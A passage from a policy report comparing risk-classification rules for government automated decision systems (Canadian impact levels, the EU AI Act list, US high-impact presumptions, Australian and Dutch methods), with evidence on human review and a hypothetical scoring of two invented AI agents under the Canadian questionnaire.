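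The list applies only to AI, so it is narrower than the Canadian Directive. The three rule-based systems that Canada's immigration department has assessed might not count as AI under the Act, however much they affect applicants.

### How a provider can exempt its own system

A provider can exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents in fixed folders.
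- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by pointing out contradictions in a report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and a person properly reviews what it finds before changing any decision.
- It prepares for an assessment without evaluating the case, for example by indexing files.

Lawmakers created the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, but the European Commission does not expect providers to estimate that risk separately. Meeting one condition is enough, even if some risk remains. However, the Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, and a system that materially influences a decision should not qualify. A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their health, reliability or finances, stays high-risk even if it meets all four conditions.

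The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, shows how this works for public benefits.

| What the system does | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags possible fraud in benefit applications for an officer to investigate | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Answers an officer's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
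| Answers an officer's factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It only retrieves existing information |
| Summarizes medical reports for an officer deciding on healthcare benefits | Exempt | The officer must still review the relevant information |
| Suggests which office or officer should assess an application | Not on the list | It does not evaluate eligibility |

The benefits office's fraud-flagging tool would be high-risk under the first example, without counting points or deducting any for safeguards. The two question-answering examples are hard to tell apart in practice, because an officer who asks whether an applicant has worked long enough to qualify is asking about both a fact and the law.

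The exemption for medical summaries is the most doubtful. Such software, like the Claim Summary Tool at Veterans Affairs Canada, can leave out an old injury even if it doesn't evaluate the claim. The EU exemption relies on officers reviewing the information behind each summary, but if they always do that, the summaries save them little time.

Many ordinary business systems were also hard to classify. In 2023, the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, classified 106 of them under a draft of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and could not clearly classify 40%. The final law and the Commission's examples may have settled some of those cases, but the study shows that a list can leave an assessor without an answer. The Canadian formula always produces a level, though that level may be wrong.

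The EU approach is stronger on systems made of several parts. The European Commission treats parts that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system, explicitly including agents that work together. A provider that splits a benefits agent into several smaller ones therefore can't exempt the one that summarizes claims by calling its work preparatory.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

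A provider that exempts its own system must still document its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected that change.

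The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty but shortens the entry. Providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where the system is available. They must still name the condition they rely on, so a reader might learn that a tool performs a "preparatory task" without learning why the provider thinks so.

The lawmakers argued that lighter paperwork is proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk, but the entry should help outsiders check whether a system poses such a risk. The lighter paperwork also reduces the provider's work only slightly, because the provider must still write the full assessment and give it to national authorities on request.

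Keeping the register is still very useful. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and its partners, points out that without it, authorities might not know which providers had exempted themselves, and so whose assessments to request. Canada has no such register for systems that departments rule out of scope.

The amendments also postponed the classification rules and the main duties for systems on the list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems they already use comply, unless a significant design change triggers the duties earlier. There is therefore no record yet of how providers use the exemption under the law in force.

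### Presumptions and waivers in the United States

US federal agencies also work from a list, but they classify their own systems, as Canadian departments do. Their rules come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption if a particular use does not fit the definition.

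With a waiver, by contrast, the system remains high-impact, but the agency excuses it from one or more of the required safeguards. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report information about the waivers they grant. To count the high-impact systems that have every safeguard, one has to subtract those with waivers.

In the latest inventory, which covers 2025, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent reconstruction of the data, counts 445 high-impact systems, or about 12% of the total. Agencies presumed that another 110 were high-impact but decided they were not, which is about one for every four systems labeled high-impact.

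A rebuttal rate of one in four could mean that the list is too broad or that agencies are too lenient. The figure alone doesn't show which, but critics can check the rebutted cases because they are in a separate category. A researcher could take a random sample of the 110 and ask, for each, what the agency would do differently if the AI gave the opposite output. If the answer is usually "refuse the application", the rebuttals are hard to defend.

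The high-impact share is close to the 13% that *AI in Action*, a government summary of an earlier inventory, gave for uses that could affect the public's rights or safety. This similarity does not show that agencies classify consistently, because the definition changed between the two inventories and the share also depends on how many harmless tools each agency reports. NASA reported 425 uses in 2025, an increase of roughly 2,260%, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology.

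FedScoop also found that agencies varied substantially in the high-impact uses they disclosed. Some variation is expected, since a space agency makes fewer decisions about people than a benefits agency. A better test would compare agencies that use the same product for the same purpose.

### Letting the worst rating decide

Both lists classify a system by its use. A worst-case rule keeps a questionnaire's separate risk ratings but takes the highest one as the result instead of adding them up.

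Australia's federal government used this kind of rule in an assessment framework it piloted in 2024. Staff rated a series of risks, such as discrimination and harm to privacy, as low, medium or high, based on likelihood and consequences. If every risk was low, the agency could stop there. If any risk was medium or high, the agency had to complete a full assessment, change the project until the risk was low, or abandon it. The highest rating therefore determined whether the agency had to do more, but unlike a Canadian impact level, it did not trigger a set of safeguards.

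Setting the tier by the worst case prevents the problem Mantelero saw in adding up effects on different rights, because a low privacy risk can't offset a high risk of discrimination. A system whose decisions have the gravest possible effects would be in the top tier, whatever its other ratings.

The disadvantage of a worst-case rule is that a single overcautious answer can raise the result. Suppose a project is harmless, but for each of eight risks there is a 10% chance that the team rates it medium by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 57%, and with 20 risks it rises to 88%. Adding questions therefore makes a high result more likely under this rule, whereas in a summed score it makes each answer a smaller share of the total.

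A worst-case rule makes sense only for questions about consequences. If the Canadian form applied the rule to all its questions, almost any system that makes decisions with personal information could end up in a high tier, because using such information gets the maximum score on the question about it.

A worst-case rule also gives teams a stronger reason to keep every rating low, because a single "moderate" could trigger a full assessment. Canadian departments almost always chose "little to no impact", even though a "moderate" answer adds only a point. A worst-case rule therefore needs a reviewer who checks the low ratings, especially when all of them are low.

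### Discussion instead of a score

Utrecht University developed the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry in 2021. It is a long set of questions that people from different professions answer together. They weigh the expected benefits of an algorithm against its effects on fundamental rights, which helps the organization decide whether to use, change or drop it. FRAIA does not score the answers or assign a tier.

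*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots, one of them unfinished at the time of writing, with organizations that included municipalities, provinces and the tax administration. Moderators from the university or a government IT group led the sessions, which had three to twenty participants. The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days. That was plenty of time for many of the algorithms, but in several cases the group needed longer to work out the effects fully.

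Participants who had doubted the value of the exercise thought better of it afterward, and many valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their choices. In some pilots, the group found no effect on fundamental rights but identified other ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible. A scored form would probably have missed these, because it scores only the problems its designers thought of.

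The praise deserves some caution because Muis helped create FRAIA, the university offers a course on it, and the organizations volunteered. Their complaints are more informative. Most found some questions unclear enough for people to interpret them differently, and several could not tell when an answer was good enough. The moderators disagreed about the ideal group size.

These are reasons to expect two groups to reach different conclusions about the same algorithm, but the pilots did not test this, since each organization discussed its own case once. An easy test would be to give one case to two groups with different moderators and compare the problems they raise.

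All the participating organizations also wanted a short scan to decide which algorithms need the full process, because they could not hold these sessions for every algorithm that might be high-risk. So a discussion can replace the score in a detailed assessment, but an organization with many systems still needs a quicker rule for choosing which ones to discuss.

Straatman and colleagues warn against using a completed FRAIA as proof that an algorithm is acceptable. A finding of disproportionate harm is a reason to change or stop the project, but a favourable discussion does not mean it should go ahead. A Canadian level is easier to enforce, because a reviewer can check whether the department took each measure the level requires.

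### One system under five rules

Canada's second employment insurance model, the triage tool for recalculating old claims, is a useful test because its Level I rating was very close to Level II. Employment and Social Development Canada's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* lists both this model and its predecessor among the systems the department currently uses.

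The table applies each rule to the facts in the published form. Except for the Canadian level, the results are estimates, since no other government has assessed the tool.

| Rule | Likely result | What decides it | Error the rule invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian score | Level I, the lowest | 30 points out of 126 | Dilution: many low answers outweigh a serious one |
| EU list | High-risk | The model influences whether someone receives a higher unemployment benefit | Dispute over categories |
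| US presumption | High-impact, unless the agency rebuts it | Whether the prediction is a principal basis for closing a case | Dispute over categories, which the agency itself settles |
| Australian worst case | Low on the department's own ratings, but a full assessment if any rating rises to medium | The highest single rating | Over-classification |
| Dutch discussion | No tier, but a list of concerns and actions | Who attends and what they notice | Inconsistency |

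The EU result is the clearest contrast with the Canadian one. The European Commission gives unemployment benefits as an example and includes systems that determine the amount or affect when people receive a benefit by prioritizing applications. Because a "no change" prediction can close the case, the department would find it hard to argue that the model only prepares work for officers.

Whether officers check every prediction would probably also decide if the system meets the US definition. If they did, the agency could argue that their review was the principal basis for the decision. But the Canadian department describes only random checks and recalculations for clients who ask about their file.

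The worst-case result is the least stable. In the assessment of the earlier model, the Government of Canada rated the health impact low partly because the amounts were too small to have a significant impact. A reviewer might consider an average loss of $900 significant. Changing that one rating to "moderate" would add a point to the Canadian score, and the newer tool would stay at Level I with 31 points. Under the Australian rule, a single medium rating would require a full assessment.

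A Dutch-style discussion might be the best way to raise issues that the other rules leave out, though it would not settle the tier. A participant could ask why the department doesn't tell claimants that software closed their recalculation, a question that a team with a Level I result doesn't have to consider.

Some of these errors are easier to correct than others because they are easier to notice. Two lawyers who disagree about whether a tool "evaluates eligibility" know what they disagree about, and an agency that over-classifies a harmless tool soon notices the extra work. Dilution is harder to see because the form looks complete and the arithmetic is correct. Inconsistency can also go unnoticed unless two groups assess the same system.

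An organization that wants to keep the Canadian questionnaire could prevent most of the dilution by letting the worst answer about consequences set a minimum tier and using the total score only to raise a system above it. The triage tool would stay at Level I on the department's present answers, but a reviewer who successfully challenged one of those answers could change its tier.

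## Attaching required measures to each level

An impact level matters only because of the measures attached to it. The table shows the eight kinds of measures that the Directive links to the four levels. It uses the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Officials have since amended the Directive, so a department should take its exact duties from the results page of the current questionnaire, which links to the requirements.

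| Measure | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Gender-based analysis | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Same notice, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Human involvement | None | None | Set points where a person intervenes, and a person makes the final decision | As Level III |
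| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Training | None | Documentation of the system | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Continuity planning | None | None | Plans for recovery and for working without the system | As Level III |
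| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

The gender-based analysis also covers characteristics other than gender, and must include measures to address any risks it finds. An individual explanation to a client must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, and the factors that led to the decision.

Many other duties do not depend on the level. Under the 2023 text, a department with any system in scope must:

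- publish the AIA before launch and update it on a schedule
- consult its lawyers from the concept stage
- test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch
- monitor outcomes afterwards
- check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date, and protect them from improper access
- assess security risks
- document the system's decisions
- keep the right to test and audit software it buys under a proprietary licence
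- release source code that the government owns, with exceptions for sensitive cases
- offer clients whatever recourse applies to the decision
- publish information on how effective and efficient the system is

A department that can't meet a requirement can ask a government-wide architecture board for an exception, according to the Government of Canada's scope guide. The responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must approve the request first. The guide does not mention publishing these exceptions, so an outsider who knows a system's level can't be sure that every measure in the table applies to it.

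### What officials proposed to change

The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have changed Level I the most. Level I systems would have needed a public notice, staff training and approval from the assistant deputy minister. At Levels I and II, people would have taken part in quality assurance and been able to override the system. The draft also removed the row on continuity planning and the option of publishing in a journal instead of getting an expert review.

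Some of the draft seems to have become policy, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's May 2026 AIA page refers to a second reporting duty that appears in the draft but not in the 2023 text. According to the page, requirements for peer review and human involvement still become stricter at higher levels, while legal consultation, testing, monitoring and recourse apply to every system.

The proposed Level I notice would cover systems like the second employment insurance model, which the department could otherwise use without telling claimants.

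### Where the large steps are

Moving from Level I to Level II changes five of the eight rows in the table, as does moving from Level II to Level III, while moving from Level III to Level IV changes only three. At Level II, a department has to let an expert examine the system and tell people more about it. At Level III, it also has to change how it makes decisions, because software can no longer make the final one.

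The boundary between Levels II and III is therefore the one that matters most to a department that wants to automate. All eleven systems whose levels appear above are at Level I or II, so the Directive did not require a person to make the final decision in any of them. In most of them an officer still makes that decision, but the department chose this and could change it later.

The department could probably have let the work permit tools give final approval without raising their level, because the tools scored 13 points below Level III and the questionnaire adds few points for replacing a person. The Directive would not have required an officer to give final approval, although immigration law might.

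Moving from Level II to Level III can also add a lot of work. If a Level III rating required an officer to confirm each of the employment insurance program's roughly 300,000 annual recalculations, and each took five minutes, the work would take 25,000 hours a year. That workload would give the department a strong reason to argue for Level II, and would push officers to confirm cases quickly if the program were rated Level III.

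A smaller step between Levels II and III would help. A Level II system could make routine decisions while officers recheck a random share of them, with the share rising as the score approaches Level III. A checklist on human intervention from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) similarly recommends oversight proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust processes where the risk to people is high. The Canadian draft's quality assurance rule moves in this direction but does not specify how many cases people should check.

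### What departments report having in place

The table compares the safeguards that departments reported on three Government of Canada forms, one for the work permit tools and one for each of the two employment insurance models. The same official completed both employment insurance forms, so the table reflects the practice of only two teams. The second column lists the 2023 text's requirements, but the form for the older employment insurance model reflects earlier rules.

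| Safeguard | Required at Levels I and II? | Work permits (II) | Insurance workload (I) | Insurance recalculations (II) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process for testing data for bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit trail of all recommendations or decisions | Yes, some record of decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human override | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recourse process | Yes, where recourse applies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
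| Process to grant, monitor and revoke access | Partly, through data protection duties | Yes | No | No |
| Consultation outside the federal government | No | Yes | No | No |
| Supporting documents made public | Only some kinds | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The last row counts the cases where a department said it had a process or analysis and the form asked whether the information was public. None of the ten was public. They cover bias testing, data quality problems, outdated data and, for the work permit tools, gender-based analysis.

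The immigration department has a reasonable argument for keeping some material secret, since applicants who knew its sorting rules could write their applications to fit them. But that argument doesn't justify withholding a summary of the bias tests, which could show whether the tools approve similar applicants from different groups at similar rates without revealing the rules.

The four safeguards listed on all three forms differ more than they appear to in the table. With the work permit tools, an officer makes the final decision on every application and so has a regular opportunity to override the tool. With the employment insurance models, an officer looks at a "no change" prediction only in a random check or when a client asks about the file. Both departments can truthfully answer that a person can override the system, but an officer seldom has the opportunity to override a "no change"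 prediction.

Audit trails differ too. The immigration department reported that its trail links each decision point to the relevant law or policy, identifies the authorized decision-maker and can help produce a notice with reasons. The employment department answered no on all three points for both models. Its trail could show when the model closed a recalculation and which version it used, but would be less help to a claimant who wants to know why the recalculation was closed.

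The department's answers on access are harder to defend. For both models, it reported no process to grant, monitor and revoke permission to use the system, although the Directive requires measures to ensure appropriate access to the data. The department may instead control access through the databases that supply each model. A reviewer could check this in a few minutes by asking who can run the model and who approved their access.

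### Required, claimed and verified

The three forms show which measures departments claim to have. An assessor should distinguish these claims from the measures the Directive requires and from those someone has checked.

Departments sometimes report doing more than their level requires. At Level II, the immigration department only had to give its staff documentation, but it reported training its officers as well. It also consulted academics, immigration lawyers and unions.

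A department can also claim a measure before completing it. On the work permit form, the Government of Canada gives a point for a completed gender-based analysis of the data. Elsewhere on the form, the department wrote that the tools "will also undergo" such an assessment. It may have meant two analyses, one of the data and one of the tools, but a reviewer should still ask for the completed analysis and check its date.

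Verification is the weakest of the three. Level I systems need no peer review. At the higher levels, even a careful reviewer working before launch can confirm only that a department has a monitoring process, because there are no results from live use to examine.

The requirements are also hard to verify because they rarely specify how well a measure has to work. Ashley Casovan told a parliamentary committee that departments trying to implement the Directive wanted to know what standards they had to meet, and that nobody had developed them, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. For example, under the 2023 text, a Level III system needs a person to make the final decision, but that person could spend an hour or ten seconds on each file.

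The 2024 draft would have improved this by requiring that, at Levels III and IV, people review the system's output for "accuracy and appropriateness". Departments would also have had to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use them to correct problems. Those records would have given a later reviewer something to check besides the department's description of its own process.

### Whether human review catches mistakes

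Human review is the most important measure in the table because it is the main safeguard against mistaken outputs becoming decisions at Levels III and IV, but the evidence that it does this reliably is poor.

VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project*, an audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, examined a project that automated part of the department's work on claims for high blood pressure. Software prepared a summary sheet for each claim, and staff used it to decide the claim. The auditors reviewed two samples of 30 claims, taken from 183 that the project completed between December 2021 and September 2022.

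VA OIG found inaccurate or inconsistent determinations in 16 of the 60 claims (27%). Some were about which blood pressure readings were predominant, and others were about whether there was enough evidence to decide without a medical exam. It also found that the summary sheets did not give staff accurate and reliable evidence.

According to Fox News, the department agreed with most of the recommendations but said the automated system never made a final decision. It also said it was still developing the technology at the time, which is a fair point, since early errors may be a poor guide to the finished system. But the human role in decisions does not excuse the results, because the errors reached veterans' claims even though people made every decision. The project would have met the Canadian requirement for a human final decision.

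The audit does not show that automation made decisions worse, because the auditors had no error rate for similar claims that staff handled without the software. They attributed most of the inaccuracies to confusing guidance, which could also affect a paper process. The audit does suggest that the training row in the Canadian table deserves more attention than it gets, since people can't correct a system's errors if they don't know what to look for.

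The case also shows that even careful reviewers can fail. If a summary leaves out half the blood pressure readings, an official who relies on it may reach the wrong decision. Canada's work permit tools present a similar risk. According to the Government of Canada's form, officers receive a spreadsheet with the sorting result and key information from each application, "to save them from having to search" for it. The department adds that officers still review all the relevant documents, so the risk depends on how often they rely on the spreadsheet alone.

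### Deferring to the machine

Critics of human review also object more generally that people tend to accept what the machine recommends, which researchers call automation bias. HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of automation that went wrong despite human oversight. The tax authorities used an AI system to identify possible fraud, and more than 20,000 parents wrongly received demands to repay significant amounts. Officials were part of that process and did not prevent the harm, but the case alone can't show how much of it came from trust in the software, harsh rules, or the officials' own suspicions.

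A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people often "rubber-stamp" automated decisions so that an organization can claim a human decided and avoid certain legal rules, according to openparliament.ca. The Canadian levels do not rule this out. A department with a Level III system could keep its software and procedure almost unchanged, add an officer who clicks "confirm", and argue that it had met the requirement.

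*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake by policymakers, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They expect a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses, as if the strengths of the two added up. But the combination can have problems of its own. For example, an officer who would have noticed a missing document in an ordinary file may not look for it in one that software has labelled routine.

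Human review can still be useful despite this evidence. The known cases are mostly failures because nobody investigates a benefit payment that an officer quietly corrected. Review can also help when it misses most errors. Suppose the benefits office's tool wrongly flags 100 claimants a month. If officers catch only 40 of them, 60 people still have their payments stopped by mistake, but without review all 100 would.

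The benefits office could find out which situation it is in, but not just from how often officers override the system. If officers override 2% of recommendations, the system could be wrong 2% of the time, with officers catching every error, or 20% of the time, with officers catching one in ten.

A better test is to mix some files with known errors into the officers' normal work and count how many they correct, before any decision takes effect. If they correct 45 of 50, the review is a real safeguard, but if they correct only five, the software is in practice making the decisions, and the department should not rely on the officers to reduce the risk. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), recommends part of this, asking organizations to log what reviewers decided and considered and to test the process on a sample of decisions.

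The immigration department already checks whether officers agree with its work permit tools. These checks could be useful if the officers decide without seeing the tool's result. If they see it first, they might agree because the result is accurate or because they defer to the tool, and the department would have no way to tell which.

The choice of reviewer matters as well. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that impact assessments should cover the competence, knowledge and moral character of the people who intervene. Character would be hard to score on a form, but a department could document its reviewers' competence by reporting how many of them have decided such cases without the software and how many files each handles in a day.

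### Having someone to appeal to

Defenders of human review can accept that officers often defer to software and still want a person in the process. Without an official to talk to, a claimant can't explain that her circumstances are unusual, present a document the system never had, or ask for a different decision. Even an official who misses most errors the first time may correct one when somebody points it out.

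This is a good argument for recourse, but it does not quite justify requiring a person to make the final decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) from human intervention. Involvement is a person's part in making the original decision, while intervention is a person's review, on request, of a significant decision that was solely automated. The regulator requires a real review in which the person could change the result.

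Canada's duty on recourse applies at every level, so a claimant may be able to appeal to a person even if no officer took part in the first decision. At Level II, a department could therefore do little human review before the decision and offer a strong appeal afterward. For reversible decisions, this might protect people better than having a hurried officer review every file, because the reviewer could concentrate on disputed cases.

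But appeals only help people who know that something went wrong. A claimant will notice if their benefit stops, but may not notice if the software wrongly closes a recalculation of it. For mistakes like that, random checks are more useful than a right to appeal.

An appeal also comes after the damage has started. A wrongly refused claimant may have to borrow money for rent while she waits, and a later payment won't necessarily undo that. The problem is worst at Level IV, where the effects tend to be irreversible and a successful appeal may help very little, so the officer's first review has to catch the mistake. Appeals are therefore least able to make up for failures in human review at the levels where the Directive relies on that review most.

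Before launching a Level III or IV system, a department should have to show that its officers catch a reasonable share of planted errors. It should have to repeat the test once the officers are used to the software. At the lower levels, it could focus more on notice, random checks and appeals. Whoever hears an appeal should start from the original documents and look at the system's output last. The employment department already does something close to this when an officer redoes the calculation for a client who asks.

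## Scoring an AI agent with the existing questionnaire

Officials wrote the Canadian questionnaire for systems that make or support decisions about people. The simplest way to test how well it works for agents is to complete it for two of them and see which answers change the score.

### Two invented agents

Both agents in this test are invented. The payment agent works for an employment insurance program. When new information arrives about an old claim, the agent reads the file, decides whether the benefit was correct, changes the payment and writes to the claimant, without an officer approving the result.

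The maintenance agent installs updates, restarts servers and frees up storage on a department's computer systems, and it can delete records. It uses no personal information and makes no administrative decisions, so it would probably fall outside the Directive, but in this hypothetical test the department assesses it anyway.

Both agents run on a language model from a private supplier that keeps the model's workings secret.

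The test uses version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire because four published forms show how many points its answers earn. The tool is open source, and the Government of Canada invites other countries and individuals to use it, so anyone who disagrees with an answer below can change that answer and repeat the test.

A few of the answers don't appear on any of the four forms, so their values have to be worked out from the maximum scores that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives for each area. The algorithm area has two questions and a maximum of 6 points. Knockri got 3 points because its algorithm is a trade secret, which leaves 3 for an algorithm that is hard to explain.

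Scoring the impact area takes more guesswork. Seven of its questions, covering reversibility, duration and the five effects on people and the environment, use a four-step scale. The forms show 1 point for the lowest step and 2 for the next, so the 3 and 4 points used here for the other two steps are assumptions. The seven questions would then account for 28 of the area's 42 points. Three yes-or-no questions account for another 10, which leaves 4 points for full automation. Partial automation scores 2.

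### The scores

The payment agent's answers are the same as those the employment department gave for its second employment insurance model, the triage tool that scored 30 points, except where the agent's design requires a different answer. Reusing these answers keeps the department's optimistic ratings, including "little to no impact" for all five effects, but it shows how many points the agent design adds.

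The maintenance agent gets the same answers where they make sense. Each deletion counts as "the decision," and deletions count as reversible on the assumption that the department keeps backups.

| Question in version 0.10.0 | Triage tool, as filed | Payment agent (invented) | Maintenance agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of not deploying: slower service | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Algorithm is a trade secret | 0 | 3 | 3 |
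| Algorithm is hard to explain | 0 | 3 (inferred) | 3 (inferred) |
| Field of the decision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial or full automation | 2 | 4 (inferred) | 4 (inferred) |
| Requires judgement or discretion | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five effects on people and the environment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses personal information in decisions about the people concerned | 6 | 6 | 0 |
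| Security classification of the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Who controls the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses several sources of data | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Connects to other IT systems | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Who collected the training data | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Who collected the input data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Analyses text files | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All other risk questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Raw impact score (maximum 126)** | **30** | **47** | **40** |
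| **Share of the maximum** | **23.8%** | **37.3%** | **31.7%** |
| **Impact level** | **I** | **II** | **II** |

Both agents are at Level II and would stay there after the 15% deduction for safeguards. The deduction would reduce the payment agent to 40 points and the maintenance agent to 34, and Level II starts at 33.

The payment agent's Level II rating is higher than the triage tool's, which seems sensible, but little of the increase comes from the agent deciding cases without an officer. That accounts for only 2 of its 17 additional points. Another 11 come from its language model, for the model's secrecy, the difficulty of explaining it, its outside training data and the text it processes. The remaining 4 are for judgement.

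A chatbot that read the same files and recommended a result to an officer would get all of those points except the last 2, for a score of 45, or 35.7%. The agent's power to change someone's payment and write to them therefore adds 1.6 percentage points.

The maintenance agent's power to delete records adds no points by itself. If the agent could only suggest deletions to an administrator, it would score 38 instead of 40, and that difference would again come entirely from the question about partial or full automation.

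That question also fits the maintenance agent badly, because both options describe a role in administrative decisions. The test selects full automation because nobody approves the agent's actions. The question about the field of the decision has no suitable answer either, so the test leaves it blank. The Government of Canada has already published a form with that question blank, for the pay assistant, after the department wrote that it would not automate any decisions.

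### How much the assumptions matter

The payment agent's level would stay the same even with much stricter answers. An assessor could reasonably say that the program is under intense public scrutiny, that its clients are vulnerable, that the stakes are very high, that the department needs new policy authority, and that the data belongs in a higher security class. Those five changes would add 14 points, for a total of 61, or 48.4%, which is still Level II.

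From there, raising any four of the effects by one step would bring the agent to 65 points and Level III. The agent can therefore reach a high level on the questionnaire, but mostly because of the program and its claimants, since a tool that only gave advice in the same program would score only 2 points lower.

More lenient answers have a larger effect. A department could choose a model whose workings are public and answer, as it did for the triage tool, that the system needs no judgement and is easy to explain. The payment agent would then score 37 points. With enough safeguards to qualify for the deduction, it would score 31 and fall to Level I, although it would still change payments without an officer.

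Those answers would not be unusual. All four departments answered that their algorithms were not hard to explain, and they disagreed about what counts as judgement. The immigration department answered yes to the judgement question for its work permit tools, which follow rules written by staff, according to the Government of Canada. The Secretariat answered no for Knockri, even though Knockri uses a language model to identify behaviours in candidates' interview answers, according to the Government of Canada. The judgement question is worth 4 points, twice the point difference between partial and full automation.

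The maintenance agent is closer to the boundary. If the department answered that the agent needed no judgement and was not hard to explain, the agent would score 33 points, the lowest score at Level II. Another lenient answer would put it at Level I.

### Changing one answer at a time

The next table changes the answers that should matter most for a system that acts. Each row starts again from the original totals.

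| Change | Effect on score | Payment agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47 (37.3%), Level II | 40 (31.7%), Level II |
| Full automation becomes partial | −2 points (−1.6 percentage points) | 45 (35.7%), Level II | 38 (30.2%), Level II |
| Reversible effects become irreversible | +3 (+2.4) | 50 (39.7%), Level II | 43 (34.1%), Level II |
| Economic impact rises from "little to no" to "moderate" | +1 (+0.8) | 48 (38.1%), Level II | 41 (32.5%), Level II |
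| Economic impact rises from "little to no" to "very high" | +3 (+2.4) | 50 (39.7%), Level II | 43 (34.1%), Level II |
| Reversibility, duration and all five effects get their worst answers | +21 (+16.7) | 68 (54.0%), Level III | 61 (48.4%), Level II |

No single change alters a level. Using several data sources instead of one adds 4 points, or 3.2 percentage points, and changes the score more than making the effects irreversible does.

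To reach Level III on consequences alone, the payment agent would need the worst answer instead of the best on six of the seven questions. The maintenance agent would stay at Level II even with the worst answer on all seven. The Directive would then not require a person to make the final decision, even though the assessor had said that the agent could cause permanent, irreversible and very serious harm to people's rights, health and income. However, an assessor who gave those answers would probably also say that the stakes were very high, which would add 4 points and bring the agent to 65, the minimum for Level III.

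The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since raised the maximum to 169 points. If these answers are still worth the same points, irreversible effects now move the score by 1.8 percentage points and full automation by 1.2.

Full automation should arguably change the score very little. A mistake that costs a claimant $900 costs the same whether an officer or an agent made it. Officers also often miss errors in a system's recommendations, and removing an officer who would have approved nearly all of them changes little.

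For a single case, this is a reasonable defence of the small gap between partial and full automation. It works less well for an agent that handles thousands of cases, because an officer who misses most errors may still notice the same odd result recurring. It also doesn't apply to the maintenance agent, whose main danger is what it can delete, not whether it replaces an official's decision.

### Questions that carry over

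Much of the questionnaire remains useful for agents. The questions about rights, health, income, reversibility and duration concern effects on people, which matter just as much when an agent causes them. The main change is that an assessor should answer these questions for each kind of action the agent can take, rather than for a single "decision", because those actions can have very different effects.

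For example, if the payment agent pays a claimant too little, the department can usually send the rest later, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent sends a letter with her medical details to the wrong address. On the current form, the assessor has to choose one answer on reversibility for both errors.

Reversibility also depends on someone noticing the error. Public Services and Procurement Canada rated the effects of its pay assistant "likely reversible" because staff could amend an incorrect transaction and the existing checks would still apply, according to the Government of Canada. Those reasons are good ones for a tool that advises human compensation agents. If the payment agent worked without those human agents, the same error would be just as easy to correct but much less likely to be noticed.

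The questions about personal information also apply to agents. In version 0.10.0, the ones that add risk points cover only information the system uses as input, although the safeguard questions also mention information it creates or the department shares. The 2025 wording adds a question about sharing to the risk section. None of these questions covers whether the system can change or delete personal information. An agent can delete a claimant's file without reading it, so a risk question for agents should cover changes and deletions too.

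Two useful questions appear in the Government of Canada's 2025 wording but not in version 0.10.0, so the scores above don't include them. One is whether the system is at heightened risk of being "an exploitation target for malicious actors", with fraud as an example. The answer for the payment agent should be yes, since anyone who can influence its decisions may be able to get money.

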